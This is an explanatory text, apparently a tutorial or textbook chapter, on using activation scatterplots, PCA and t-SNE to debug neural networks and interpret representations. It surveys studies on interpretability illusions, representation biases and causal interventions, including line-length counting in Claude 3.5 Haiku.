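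| Weight | tanh outputs for inputs 1 and 2 | Estimated information | ReLU outputs for inputs 1 and 2 | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 and 0.04 | 1 bit | 0.02 and 0.04 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.46 and 0.76 | 2 bits | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | 0.995 and 0.99999 | 1 bit | 3 and 6 | 1.5 bits |

Weights tend to grow during training. As the weight increases, the tanh outputs first spread over separate intervals and then crowd together at the ends of the function's range, so the estimate rises and then falls. The ReLU outputs keep moving apart, so their estimate never falls.

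Saxe and colleagues also found compression in tanh networks trained without any randomness in the choice of examples, which counts against the proposed cause. They found other networks that did well on new data without compressing, which counts against the proposed benefit. The dispute continued over how to choose the intervals. In 2019, Chelombiev and colleagues adapted the intervals to each layer's range of activations and did find compression in some, but not all, networks with activation functions that don't flatten out.

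Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the leftward drift in such tanh networks depends on the chosen intervals, so anyone publishing an information plane should give the interval width and repeat the plot with other widths.

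## Using scatterplots to find errors in data and models

Activation scatterplots also help people choose which of many thousands of inputs to inspect. A dot among dots of another class may mean that a photograph is mislabelled or that the network made a mistake, and looking at the photograph usually shows which.

### A debugging procedure

In this constructed example, a network sorts photographs from wildlife cameras into foxes, cats, badgers and deer. The 12,000 photographs are split at random into 8,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for a final test. The analyst may examine the validation photographs freely. The network's answer matches the label on 1,760 test photographs, or 88%.

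1. Plot a late layer. The analyst records the penultimate layer for the validation photographs and makes a t-SNE map, which shows four islands. Training photographs can go on a map too, but a network that has memorised a wrong label may place the photograph with its wrong class, where it doesn't stand out. Training a second network on half the set and plotting the other half avoids this.
2. Colour the dots by their true label and pick out those lying among another class. There are 66 of them.
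3. Recolour by prediction, confidence (the probability the network gives its answer) and metadata. Coloured by prediction, 56 of the 66 dots match their surroundings, most with confidence above 0.9. The network therefore disagrees with 56 labels, but the colours can't show which of the two is right. The metadata show that 33 of the dots come from one labelling batch and 20 from camera 7, which took only 10% of all the photographs.
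4. Open the raw inputs. In 36 photographs the label is wrong, including all 33 from the one batch. Another 20 show correctly labelled foxes, all from camera 7, that the network classifies as cats. The last 10 look ordinary. For comparison, the analyst opens 66 other photographs at random and finds no wrong labels and 7 photographs from camera 7.
5. Confirm with nearest neighbours in the full space. For 56 of the dots, at least 8 of the 10 nearest neighbours belong to the surrounding class. The 10 ordinary photographs have neighbours mostly of their own class, so t-SNE misplaced them and the analyst drops them. Camera 7 stands in a garden and has mostly photographed cats, so the network may be relying on the background. When the analyst replaces the background with plain grey, the network recognises 17 of the 20 foxes. The same change makes little difference to 20 foxes from other cameras.
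6. Correct the data or the model. In the faulty batch, someone had swapped the codes for fox and cat. The batch contains 240 photographs, of which 160 are in the training set, 40 in validation and 40 in the test set. The analyst corrects them all, including 7 validation photographs that had not stood out on the map. The analyst then retrains the network, first with the corrected labels and then also with every photograph cropped to the animal.
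7. Measure again on held-out data.

| Network | Test labels | Correct out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1,760 (88.0%) |
| Original | Corrected | 1,790 (89.5%) |
| Retrained with corrected labels | Corrected | 1,812 (90.6%) |
| Retrained with corrected labels and cropped photographs | Corrected | 1,850 (92.5%) |

Correcting the test labels raised the score by 30 photographs without any change to the network. The network's answers were right for 35 of the 40 mislabelled test photographs and matched the wrong label for the other 5. Debugging therefore accounts for 60 of the 90 photographs gained. If the analyst had corrected only the test labels that differed from the network's answers, the score would have risen by 35 instead of 30. Choosing which test labels to correct by a rule that ignores those answers, such as one based on batch number, is safer. Retraining the original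 network from new random weights would show how much these totals vary by chance.

### Faults and innocent explanations

| Fault | Sign on the map | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Dots deep inside another class's island | Unusual examples with correct labels | Open the inputs |
| Duplicates | Tight knots of dots, or dots almost on top of each other | Different inputs that are very simple or much alike, such as nearly blank pages | Compare the original files |
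| Spurious cue | Dots group by source, such as camera or hospital, more than by class | The sources really supply different kinds of case | Remove or change the cue |
| Classes the model confuses | Two colours mix in one region | The classes separate along directions that the map doesn't show | Count the wrong predictions for each pair of classes |
| Shift between training and live data | Live inputs fill regions with few training inputs | The network handles the new inputs correctly | Label a sample of live inputs and measure accuracy |

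Duplicates do the most harm when copies of the same input are in both the training and test sets, because the network can then score well by memorizing training examples. Projecting training and live inputs together can show whether the live inputs have shifted away from the training data.

*VibE* (2025), which describes a tool for analysing errors in vision models, reports that viewing sample images from a cluster helped users judge whether its members really had something in common.

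### Interactive tools

Interactive tools let analysts recolour, filter and inspect points without writing code for each step. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool from Apple that draws 4 million points at 60 frames per second on an M1 Pro chip, and more than 10 million at 25 frames per second. It runs in a web browser or a Python notebook and links the scatterplot to a data table, metadata charts and a nearest-neighbour search. According to the paper, scatterplots built on general plotting libraries such as Plotly perform poorly beyond a few thousand points.

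The alternatives include TensorBoard's Embedding Projector, from 2016, and WizMap, which also handles millions of points in a browser. Nomic Atlas is a commercial cloud service, and Latent Scope uses sparse autoencoders for searching and clustering. DataMapPlot mainly produces static figures for papers and talks. Emblaze, a notebook tool by Sivaraman and colleagues, is better suited to comparing two versions of a model. Their main example has 50,000 words.

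The speeds for Embedding Atlas are for drawing a finished map, and computing a map of millions of vectors takes much longer. If the user supplies only text or images, the tool computes the vectors with a separate embedding model, so the map shows how that model represents the data. An analyst who wants to debug a different network has to project its recorded activations first and load the resulting coordinates. The tool bases its automatic cluster labels on the density of dots on the map, so distortions in the map also affect the labels.

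### Light and dark digits

In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017), Rauber, Fadel and colleagues applied t-SNE to image classifiers before and after training. They measured class separation by the share of each point's six nearest neighbours in the plot that had the same class. For 2,000 MNIST test digits, the share was 89% for the raw pixels, 84% for the last hidden layer before training and 98% for the same layer after training. Most of the separation in the final plot therefore existed before training.

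Their most useful discovery came from SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house-number digits. On the map of a trained convolutional network (one that applies the same weights across the image), each digit formed two clusters. They selected dots, looked at the corresponding images, and found that one cluster held dark digits on light backgrounds and the other held light digits on dark backgrounds.

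This distinction doesn't matter for reading a number, so they tried to remove it by converting every image to a greyscale picture of its edges, in which both kinds of digit look alike. They then trained the networks again. The convolutional network's test accuracy rose by 0.65 percentage points from 93.76%. A simpler network of fully connected layers gained 3.96 points from 77.38%, classifying 1,030 more test images correctly. The double clusters disappeared from both maps.

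The plot led to a better model, but the improvement doesn't prove that the split between light and dark digits caused the errors. The edge filter also removed colour and gradual changes in brightness, and researchers already knew that normalising contrast sometimes helped on these images. The convolutional network had also classified most digits correctly despite the split.

Rauber and colleagues also found a wrong label on one of the two training images on the map that the convolutional network had misclassified. A list of errors would have revealed this label just as easily, but it would have left out two 7s that the network classified correctly. The network had placed them beside the 1s, which they resembled. Rauber and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to work around these two images and might fail on similar new ones, though they warn against drawing conclusions from a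 few dots.

### Why a colony counter fails

Overlapping classes are harder to interpret than separate ones. Rauber and colleagues point out that clear separation implies an easy classification task, but overlap in the plot doesn't necessarily imply a hard one. A signal-processing researcher told Sivaraman and colleagues that t-SNE is of little use when an embedding works badly, because the clusters are mixed and the plot doesn't show why.

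In *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*, Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026) used PCA and t-SNE to plot the final outputs of MicrobiaNet, a network that counts bacterial colonies on a laboratory plate. It sorts small cropped images into seven classes: one to six colonies, or something else, such as dust. The network has trouble with three or more colonies. On the plots, the classes for one colony, two colonies and non-colonies formed distinct clusters, but the classes for three to six colonies overlapped almost completely. A table of true against predicted classes had already shown that most errors were between neighbouring counts, so the plots confirmed the problem but didn't explain it.

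One possible cause of the overlap was the uneven mix of classes. Half of the 28,418 images show a single colony, while only 3–4% show five and a similar share show six. MicrobiaNet's developers had expected a more even mix to help. Zheng and colleagues randomly removed training images until each class had 571, then retrained the model. The F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.76, and the same four classes still overlapped. They conclude that the uneven mix has little effect.

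Balancing the classes also cut the training set from 17,050 images to 3,997, which makes that experiment less decisive. With the smaller, balanced set, the network found 48% of the five-colony images instead of 26%, but only 24% of its "five" answers were correct, down from 42%. Zheng and colleagues also tried training losses designed for uneven classes, which don't require discarding images, and saw no measurable improvement. This result supports their conclusion better, although they give no figures for it.

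They then merged the four overlapping classes into one and retrained, which gave an F1 score of 0.92. Most of the improvement over 0.82 came from merging the classes, since the original network already scores 0.91 if its answers from three to six count as a single class. Retraining added only 0.01. The merged class is also of little use for counting, because a plate's total is the sum of the counts for its images.

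Zheng and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the visual similarity of the images. That is plausible, but the overlap doesn't show whether the images lack the necessary detail or the network fails to extract it. To find out, several people could count the colonies independently. If they disagreed about as often as the network made mistakes, the images would be the more likely cause.

### Plotting units to study forgetting

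A dot can represent a unit instead of an input. The analyst describes each unit by its activations on a fixed set of inputs and places units with similar activations close together. When Rauber and colleagues did this for an MNIST network, the units that best distinguished 8s from other digits were scattered before training and close together afterwards. In the SVHN network, unit 460 was active mainly for 3s on a light background, which formed one of the two clusters of 3s.

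*Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) introduced M-PHATE, which follows units through training. The method first rescales each unit's activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then builds a graph that connects similar units at the same training step and each unit to itself at other steps. The resulting map shows each unit as a path.

Gigante and colleagues used a map of a network's units to study catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Their networks learned to classify MNIST digits two at a time, in five successive tasks. In networks that forgot badly, the arrangement of units tended to collapse when the task changed. To measure this, they grouped the units on the map before and after each change and calculated how well the groupings agreed. Across nine combinations of task setting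 and training method, agreement had a correlation of −0.94 with final error, so networks with better agreement tended to have lower error.

Most of that correlation comes from the hardest setting, in which the network had to choose among all ten digits without being told the current task. The three networks in that setting had the highest errors and the least stable groups. For the other six combinations, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about −0.1. A collapse on the map may therefore be a sign of severe forgetting, but the map is a poor guide to smaller differences in forgetting.

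Gigante and colleagues also trained eight networks to see whether the map could reveal poor generalisation. Some used different methods to limit overfitting, and two had to memorise random labels or random pixels. The less the units spread out on the map, the larger the gap between training and validation error, with a rank correlation of −0.98. When they made the maps from training data alone, the correlation was still −0.95. This could be useful when there are no validation data, though measuring the gap directly is simpler when there are. With only eight networks, some trained on meaningless data, it's unclear how well the method would work for ordinary models.

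### Do the plots help people find faults?

There is little controlled evidence that activation scatterplots help people find faults faster or more accurately than tables of errors do. The closest studies tested other kinds of plot or made a different comparison.

Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023), in *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, asked 20 people to find errors made by vision models on video of a construction site. Ten could search only with a query language, and the other ten also had a scatterplot and a timeline. In 20 minutes, the group with plots collected an average of 20 images for each of 11 kinds of classification error, compared with 6 for the other group. On average, 5.6 of the ten people with plots found each kind of error, compared with 3.6 of the ten without. The scatterplot's axes were the scores of two models rather than projected activations.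 The timeline may also have produced much of the benefit, since errors in video often last for many frames.

In *AnchorViz*, Chen, Suh and colleagues (2018) tested an interactive map on which users arranged web pages by their similarity to examples they had chosen. The map computed similarity from the words on each page, not from a network's activations. Sixteen people used it to look for pages that a cooking-page classifier had got wrong, and found 41 errors each on average. All but one found errors at a higher rate than automatic sampling methods did. Chen and colleagues had planned a controlled comparison but dropped it after a pilot with four people, because learning the tool and the task took too long. In a follow-up, also titled *AnchorViz*, Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019) report that early in training, people using the map labelled fewer examples to build classifiers comparable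 to those built with keyword search and uncertainty sampling.

Other work compares or improves displays without testing a scatterplot against a table. *DendroMap* (2022) describes a study in which participants looked for label errors, among other tasks, using either nested rectangles or a grid of images arranged by t-SNE. *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks* (2018) uses no projection and instead sorts a table of labels against predictions to put the combinations with the most disagreements first. This suggests that researchers should compare an activation map with a well-designed table, not just a raw list.

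The most rigorous test covers the step after a group of errors is found, when someone has to say what the errors have in common. PlaneSpot, a method from *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), reduces penultimate-layer activations to two dimensions and uses the result, along with the network's confidence, to find groups of errors automatically. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) compared PlaneSpot with Domino, which uses a different embedding and clustering method, and with random selections of errors. Fifteen people with some training in machine learning saw each group as a grid of 20 images, with no scatterplot, and described where they thought the model did badly.

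Johnson and colleagues then collected new images matching each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object:

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Average number of the 20 images that fit the description |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
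| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's groups did significantly better than random errors. PlaneSpot's groups were as easy to describe as Domino's, but the descriptions were less often correct. Across both methods, 61% of descriptions were correct, as were 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images. All three people who saw the same group gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time.

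Johnson and colleagues suggest that a coherent group can mislead because these methods pick out errors and leave out similar images the model classified correctly. If ten misclassified foxes on a map are all standing in snow, the analyst needs to check the network's accuracy on other foxes in snow before concluding that snow causes the errors.

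## Why an accurate plot can still mislead about computation

A plot can pass every check against the full activation vectors, including neighbour scores and silhouette scores, and still mislead about what matters most to the network's computation. The variance a feature takes up depends on more than how much the network uses it, so the most visible structure may not be the most important to the computation.

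### Two features learned equally well

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to give two yes-or-no answers about a list of binary inputs. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The answers were statistically independent and had separate output units. The networks learned to give both with perfect accuracy on new inputs.

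They then measured how much of the penultimate layer's variance each feature explained. For a feature that is "yes" half the time, this share is (D/2)² divided by the total variance, where D is the distance between the average "yes" vector and the average "no" vector. In *Representation biases*, an essay on what the experiments mean for neuroscience, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported a share of over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. The average "yes" and "no" vectors were therefore about three times as far apart for the easy feature as for the hard one, since D is proportional to the square root of the share and √10 ≈ 3.2.

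The output layer can make up for this difference. If the easy feature has a value of +3 or −3 along its direction and the hard one has a value of +1 or −1, output weights of 1 and 3, respectively, turn both into +3 or −3.

On the first two principal components, the dots formed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature. The hard feature appeared on the third component, or on the fourth, fifth or sixth when the networks had to learn two, three or four easy features. t-SNE showed the hard feature more clearly when there was one easy feature, but when there were four, the hard feature was difficult to see in the t-SNE plots too.

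Plots made during training would also mislead. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature. The most visible change during that period would be the easy feature's two clusters moving apart, even though the network was learning the hard feature.

### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

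One cause is that networks usually learn simple features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

The other cause is that a network can encode a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, two hidden units can encode XOR in both of the ways below. Encoding A comes from the earlier XOR network. Encoding B uses ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), which the output unit adds.

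| Input | Encoding A | Encoding B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Encoding A maps the two inputs whose XOR is 1 to the same point, and encoding B does this for the two inputs whose XOR is 0, so neither encoding can be computed from the other. The XOR value explains only 9% of the variance in A and 33% in B, even though both layers exist only to compute XOR. The rest of the variance comes from differences between inputs with the same XOR value.

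To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues also measured the variance explained by every possible pattern of the hard feature's inputs. The gap between the two features remained large in networks that had learned both at once. It disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and the hard feature sometimes explained slightly more variance.

Other details of training had similar effects. Features that were "yes" in 10% of the examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones that were "yes" in 50%. In transformers that gave several answers in sequence, the earlier answers generally accounted for more. But the bias sometimes favoured the harder feature. ResNets that classified single objects represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. An analyst therefore can't correct a plot by assuming that it understates the harder feature.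 These were small networks trained on artificial data, though Lampinen and colleagues cite compatible results from ResNets trained on ImageNet.

### Comparisons between networks

Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by measuring the distances between all pairs of inputs in each and correlating the two sets of distances. For encodings A and B, the correlation is −0.89, so the two networks look nearly opposite even though they compute exactly the same function on these inputs.

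Comparisons of the trained networks were similarly surprising. A network that had learned both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Some networks trained on hard features looked more like networks trained on easier features than like others trained on the same hard features. Cosine distance gave much the same results.

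Neuroscientists use this analysis to compare artificial networks with brains. *Representation biases* suggests that very different networks may match brain recordings about equally well because simple features, which any of them would learn, dominate the comparison.

### Variance and use in language models

A direct way to test a PCA plot is to run the network on only the components that the plot shows. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, did this with GPT-2 by reducing the residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 to its leading components:

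| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Massive activations are probably part of the reason an accurate plot can mislead about computation. Two dimensions held 90% of the variance after block 3, so almost everything else the model uses was in the remaining 10%. The explained variance on a plot's axes is therefore a very poor estimate of how much of the computation the plot shows.

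However, the variance along a direction is somewhat related to how much the network uses it. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured how strongly the MLPs in a language model amplify or shrink about 1,000 directions in each block it tested, and found that amplification rose with variance. At block 22, the MLPs shrank random directions about four times as much as principal axes and directions for concepts.

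A plot of the highest-variance axes could easily miss a small component that is important to the model's computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes one such component. For each word or word piece in the vocabulary, the researchers found the direction that makes Claude more likely to say it now or later. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and they account for a median of 6–7% of the variance of a concept's vector. When the researchers suppressed this component of the activations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

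### Computing on encrypted data

In the extreme case, a system computes correctly on data that shows no visible pattern. *Representation biases* gives the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them first. Decrypting the result gives the right answer.

A toy version of a scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 shows how this is possible. Choose a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit m (0 or 1), pick random whole numbers q and r, with r small, and compute

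c = 101q + 2r + m

To decrypt c, divide it by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd. With q = 7 and r = 3, the bit 1 becomes 714. With q = 4 and r = 5, it becomes 415. Someone without the secret number can still compute with these:

- 714 + 415 = 1,129, which leaves a remainder of 18. This is even, so the result is 0, the XOR of the two bits.
- 714 × 415 = 296,310, which leaves a remainder of 77. This is odd, so the result is 1, the AND of the two bits.

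Any function of binary inputs can be built from XOR, AND and the constant 1. Real schemes use far larger numbers and keep the remainders from growing too large.

If a layer held such numbers, a scatterplot coloured by the bit would look like noise. The plot would be accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude that the layer had lost the bit or that later layers couldn't use it. Such codes are possible, but that is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce them. The essay notes that computing on encrypted data is too slow for many purposes, and suggests that such practical limits may lead trained networks to use more readable formats.

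### When a simplified model meets new data

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a low-dimensional picture of a transformer predicts the transformer's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained two-layer models on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

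It does this with attention. Each position has a query vector and a key vector, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match its query. Plots showed these vectors arranged by nesting depth, much as in a human-written algorithm for the same task. Friedman and colleagues then built the simplification into the model by replacing every key and query with its projection onto a few leading directions computed from 1,000 training strings.

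With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket arrangements from the training data. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. With eight directions, the simplified model failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. The leading directions captured coarse facts, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but missed finer distinctions that the original relied on.

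In another simplification, Friedman and colleagues made each position attend only to its best match. The simplified model behaved much like the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. An analyst relying on it would therefore have made the opposite error and overestimated the original.

The projection test was repeated on four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified models matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one attention head cut agreement on these words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

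Computing the directions from more varied data might have helped, but a feature that matters only for difficult inputs may still have too little variance to appear in the leading components, as with the hard feature in the two-answer networks. The models were also small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part at a time.

### One unit, several apparent meanings

The choice of dataset can also change what a single axis seems to mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual units. In one dataset, a unit often appeared to encode a single simple concept, but in another it appeared to encode a different one. The same happened with linear combinations of units, so principal components and probe directions carry the same risk.

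"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion that a unit encodes a single, simple concept partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to the fact that ordinary text collections cover only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Suppose a unit responds to both dates and French words. The sentences that activate it most would all contain dates in a set of news reports without any French, and would all contain French in a set of novels with few dates. Both lists are accurate, but an analyst who saw only one would describe the unit too narrowly.

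Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a related problem in Gemma 3 27B, a much newer model. They trained a linear probe to separate true from false answers to simple yes-or-no questions, and it separated them cleanly on held-out questions. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The true and false answers switched sides on the probe's axis. The same happened in Qwen3 14B.

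One explanation is that the axis had always represented the answer the model was expected to give. So the researchers trained a second probe that also had to work on opposite day, and tested it during longer conversations, including one where the model discussed its own consciousness and another where it described the spiritual power of chakras. Answers to general science questions mostly stayed on the correct side, but answers about the topic of the conversation switched sides. The model's own answers also changed, with its accuracy on questions about chakras falling from 78% to 0%.

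Stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect, which fits the idea that the vectors depend on the role the model is playing. The change was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and slight in the 4-billion one. The axis label on a plot of true and false statements may therefore hold only for contexts like those used to find the axis.

### Does a causal test solve the problem?

A common reply is that a pattern shouldn't count as a representation just because it is visible. *Representation biases* adopts a two-part criterion from researchers including Rosa Cao and Ben Baker. One must be able to decode the information reliably from the pattern, and changing the pattern must change the system's behaviour as expected. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly say that a successful probe supports only a weak claim about a feature, and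 they require an intervention for the strongest claims.

Both features in the two-answer networks meet this criterion. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse every easy answer without changing any hard ones by shifting the activations along the easy feature's direction. Shifting them along the hard feature's direction likewise reversed the hard answers without changing the easy ones, unless the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed smaller shifts because its two classes lay closer together.

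The criterion therefore guards against patterns that the network doesn't use, but it doesn't reveal features that the analyst missed. An analyst who saw only the first two principal components would test the easy feature, get a clear positive result and have no reason to look for another. *Representation biases* compares this to searching under a streetlight. If researchers use plots to choose what to test, their causal tests will have the same biases as the plots.

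A strong intervention can also hide other causes. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when *a* + *b* is above zero, and an input gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. Setting *a* to −10 changes the output to "no", which makes *a* look decisive. But setting *a* to −1, its usual value for the opposite case, leaves the sum at 1 and the output at "yes".

Even a successful intervention may work through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, warn that changing behaviour through a set of directions doesn't show that those directions hold the relevant feature. Suppose there are two units, where the first is +1 or −1 depending on the feature but has no effect on the output, and the second affects the output but is always 0. A probe along the diagonal direction (1, 1) can read the feature perfectly. Replacing the diagonal part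 of (1, 0) with that of (−1, 0) gives (0, −1), which changes the output through the second unit. Both the probe and the intervention therefore suggest that the diagonal carries the feature to the output, although the network never used either unit to do this.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion also rules out some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

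Causal effects also vary with context. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested directions for 50 concepts in four families of language models. When a direction was a poor match for how the model represented the concept in a particular context, pushing activations along it could suppress the concept instead of promoting it. A test that succeeds on one set of prompts therefore needs repeating on others.

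*Representation biases* recommends starting from a full description of the system's behaviour and asking which parts the known features fail to explain. This is easy in the two-answer networks. When only the first two principal components are kept, accuracy stays perfect on the easy answers but falls to chance on the hard ones, so something important must lie outside the plot. The same test is worth running on any network, but passing it is not conclusive. Nobody can list everything a language model does, and Friedman and colleagues' simplified models passed when the data was familiar.

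*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) illustrates how much an analysis can leave unexamined. It studied a language model on the standard task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed 99.7% of the variance at the final token, but the 15 features identified as carrying information about the names explained only 30.7%. We can't tell from the other features' share of the variance whether they also help to choose the name.

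## Testing a plotted structure by changing it

Researchers can test their interpretation of a plotted shape by changing the activations and seeing how the model's behavior changes. If a language model represents the length of a line of text as a position along a curve, then moving an activation vector further along that curve should make the model behave as if the line were longer. Researchers have run such tests on the activations behind several well-known plots, and some results contradicted the obvious interpretation.

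### The procedure

1. Write down what the shape predicts. If these dimensions hold the character count, removing them should harm line breaking and little else. If the count also lies on a continuous curve, points between the plotted dots should behave like intermediate counts.
2. Isolate the subspace, the set of directions that contains the shape. The usual way is to average the activation vectors for each value and run PCA on the averages. If the columns of a matrix U are k perpendicular directions of length 1, the part of a vector h inside the subspace is UUᵀh.
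3. Remove that part. With m as the average over all inputs, replace h with h − UUᵀ(h − m). Some researchers set m to zero, but this can produce vectors unlike any that the network normally has.
4. Move the point along the shape. To change the value from x to y, replace h with h + UUᵀ(μ_y − μ_x), where μ_x and μ_y are the average vectors for those values.
5. Do the same in a random subspace with k dimensions, and also swap the whole vector to see the largest effect one could expect.
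6. Repeat on inputs that played no part in finding U.

Suppose the subspace consists of the first two of three coordinates, and the average vectors are (1, 0, 4) for Monday and (0.6, 0.8, 4.5) for Tuesday. Step 4 then turns a Monday vector of (1.2, 0.1, 5) into (0.8, 0.9, 5). The third coordinate stays the same. In the first two coordinates, the original vector differs from the Monday average by (0.2, 0.1), and the new vector differs from the Tuesday average by the same amount.

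Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions is a fairly weak control. Six random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain on average only 6/4,096, or 0.15%, of a vector's squared length, while six principal components may contain most of it. Removing the components could therefore do more harm just because it changes the vector more. A stricter control moves the vector the same distance in a random direction.

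### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Many emails and source-code files have line breaks at a fixed width. To continue such a text, a language model has to compute how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit, although it receives only tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published online in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability.

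A linear probe after layer 1 recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985, so its predictions explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. A linear probe can work equally well whether the counts lie on a straight line or a curve. For example, on the helix (cos t, sin t, t), a probe that reads only the third coordinate recovers t perfectly.

To find the shape, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. The first six components captured 95% of the variance. The averages trace a twisting, helix-like curve on the first three components and a more complex twist on the next three. The shape alone is weak evidence, since PCA produces curves from almost any smooth series. The averages also leave out a lot of scatter. Probes trained to identify the exact count from individual vectors had a typical error of five characters.

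The interventions are stronger evidence. Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading components at one early layer. As a baseline, they removed a random subspace of the same size. Removing the leading components greatly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

For the second test, they used a text wrapped at 50 characters whose last line had reached 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", takes ten more with its full stop and space, so the model should break the line. They replaced the average vector for 42 with the average for other counts, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring layers. This swap within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

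These two tests show that the model uses the count held in the six dimensions, but not that the curve matters, because swapping one average for another could work no matter how the 150 averages were arranged. The evidence about the curve comes from the next step, where the model compares the count with the line width. Attention compares vectors using a dot product, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. If a count i and a width k lay on a straight line, their dot product would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing as the count rises, with no peak when the line of text is full. If they lie on a circle at angles θ_i and θ_k, it is proportional to cos(θ_i − θ_k), which peaks when the angles match.

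Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads whose weights rotate the two curves to align them with a small offset, so that they match best when the line is nearly full. The rotation raised the highest cosine similarity between the directions for counts and widths from about 0.25 to nearly 1. A random head in the same layer showed almost none of this pattern.

They also used their account to predict errors on altered text. Some of the heads that measure line length also respond to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting it into the aluminium text without changing the line's length diverted those heads' attention and disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and those with the largest effects mostly looked like code or delimiters.

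Gurnee and colleagues warn that directions found by PCA may also carry other features, in which case removing them would damage more than the count. They consider the removal justified here because the count is active at nearly every token. Their swap used a single text, and they did not study how the model chooses a width when earlier lines differ. They first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They later found the right ones using sparse features, which come from the same family of methods as sparse autoencoders.

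### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues plotted the vectors for days and months in several language models and found them in calendar order around a circle. They then gave the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 10 of 144 month questions and 8 of 49 day questions right, about as many as it would get by guessing. A model can therefore have a clear circle without being able to use it for this task.

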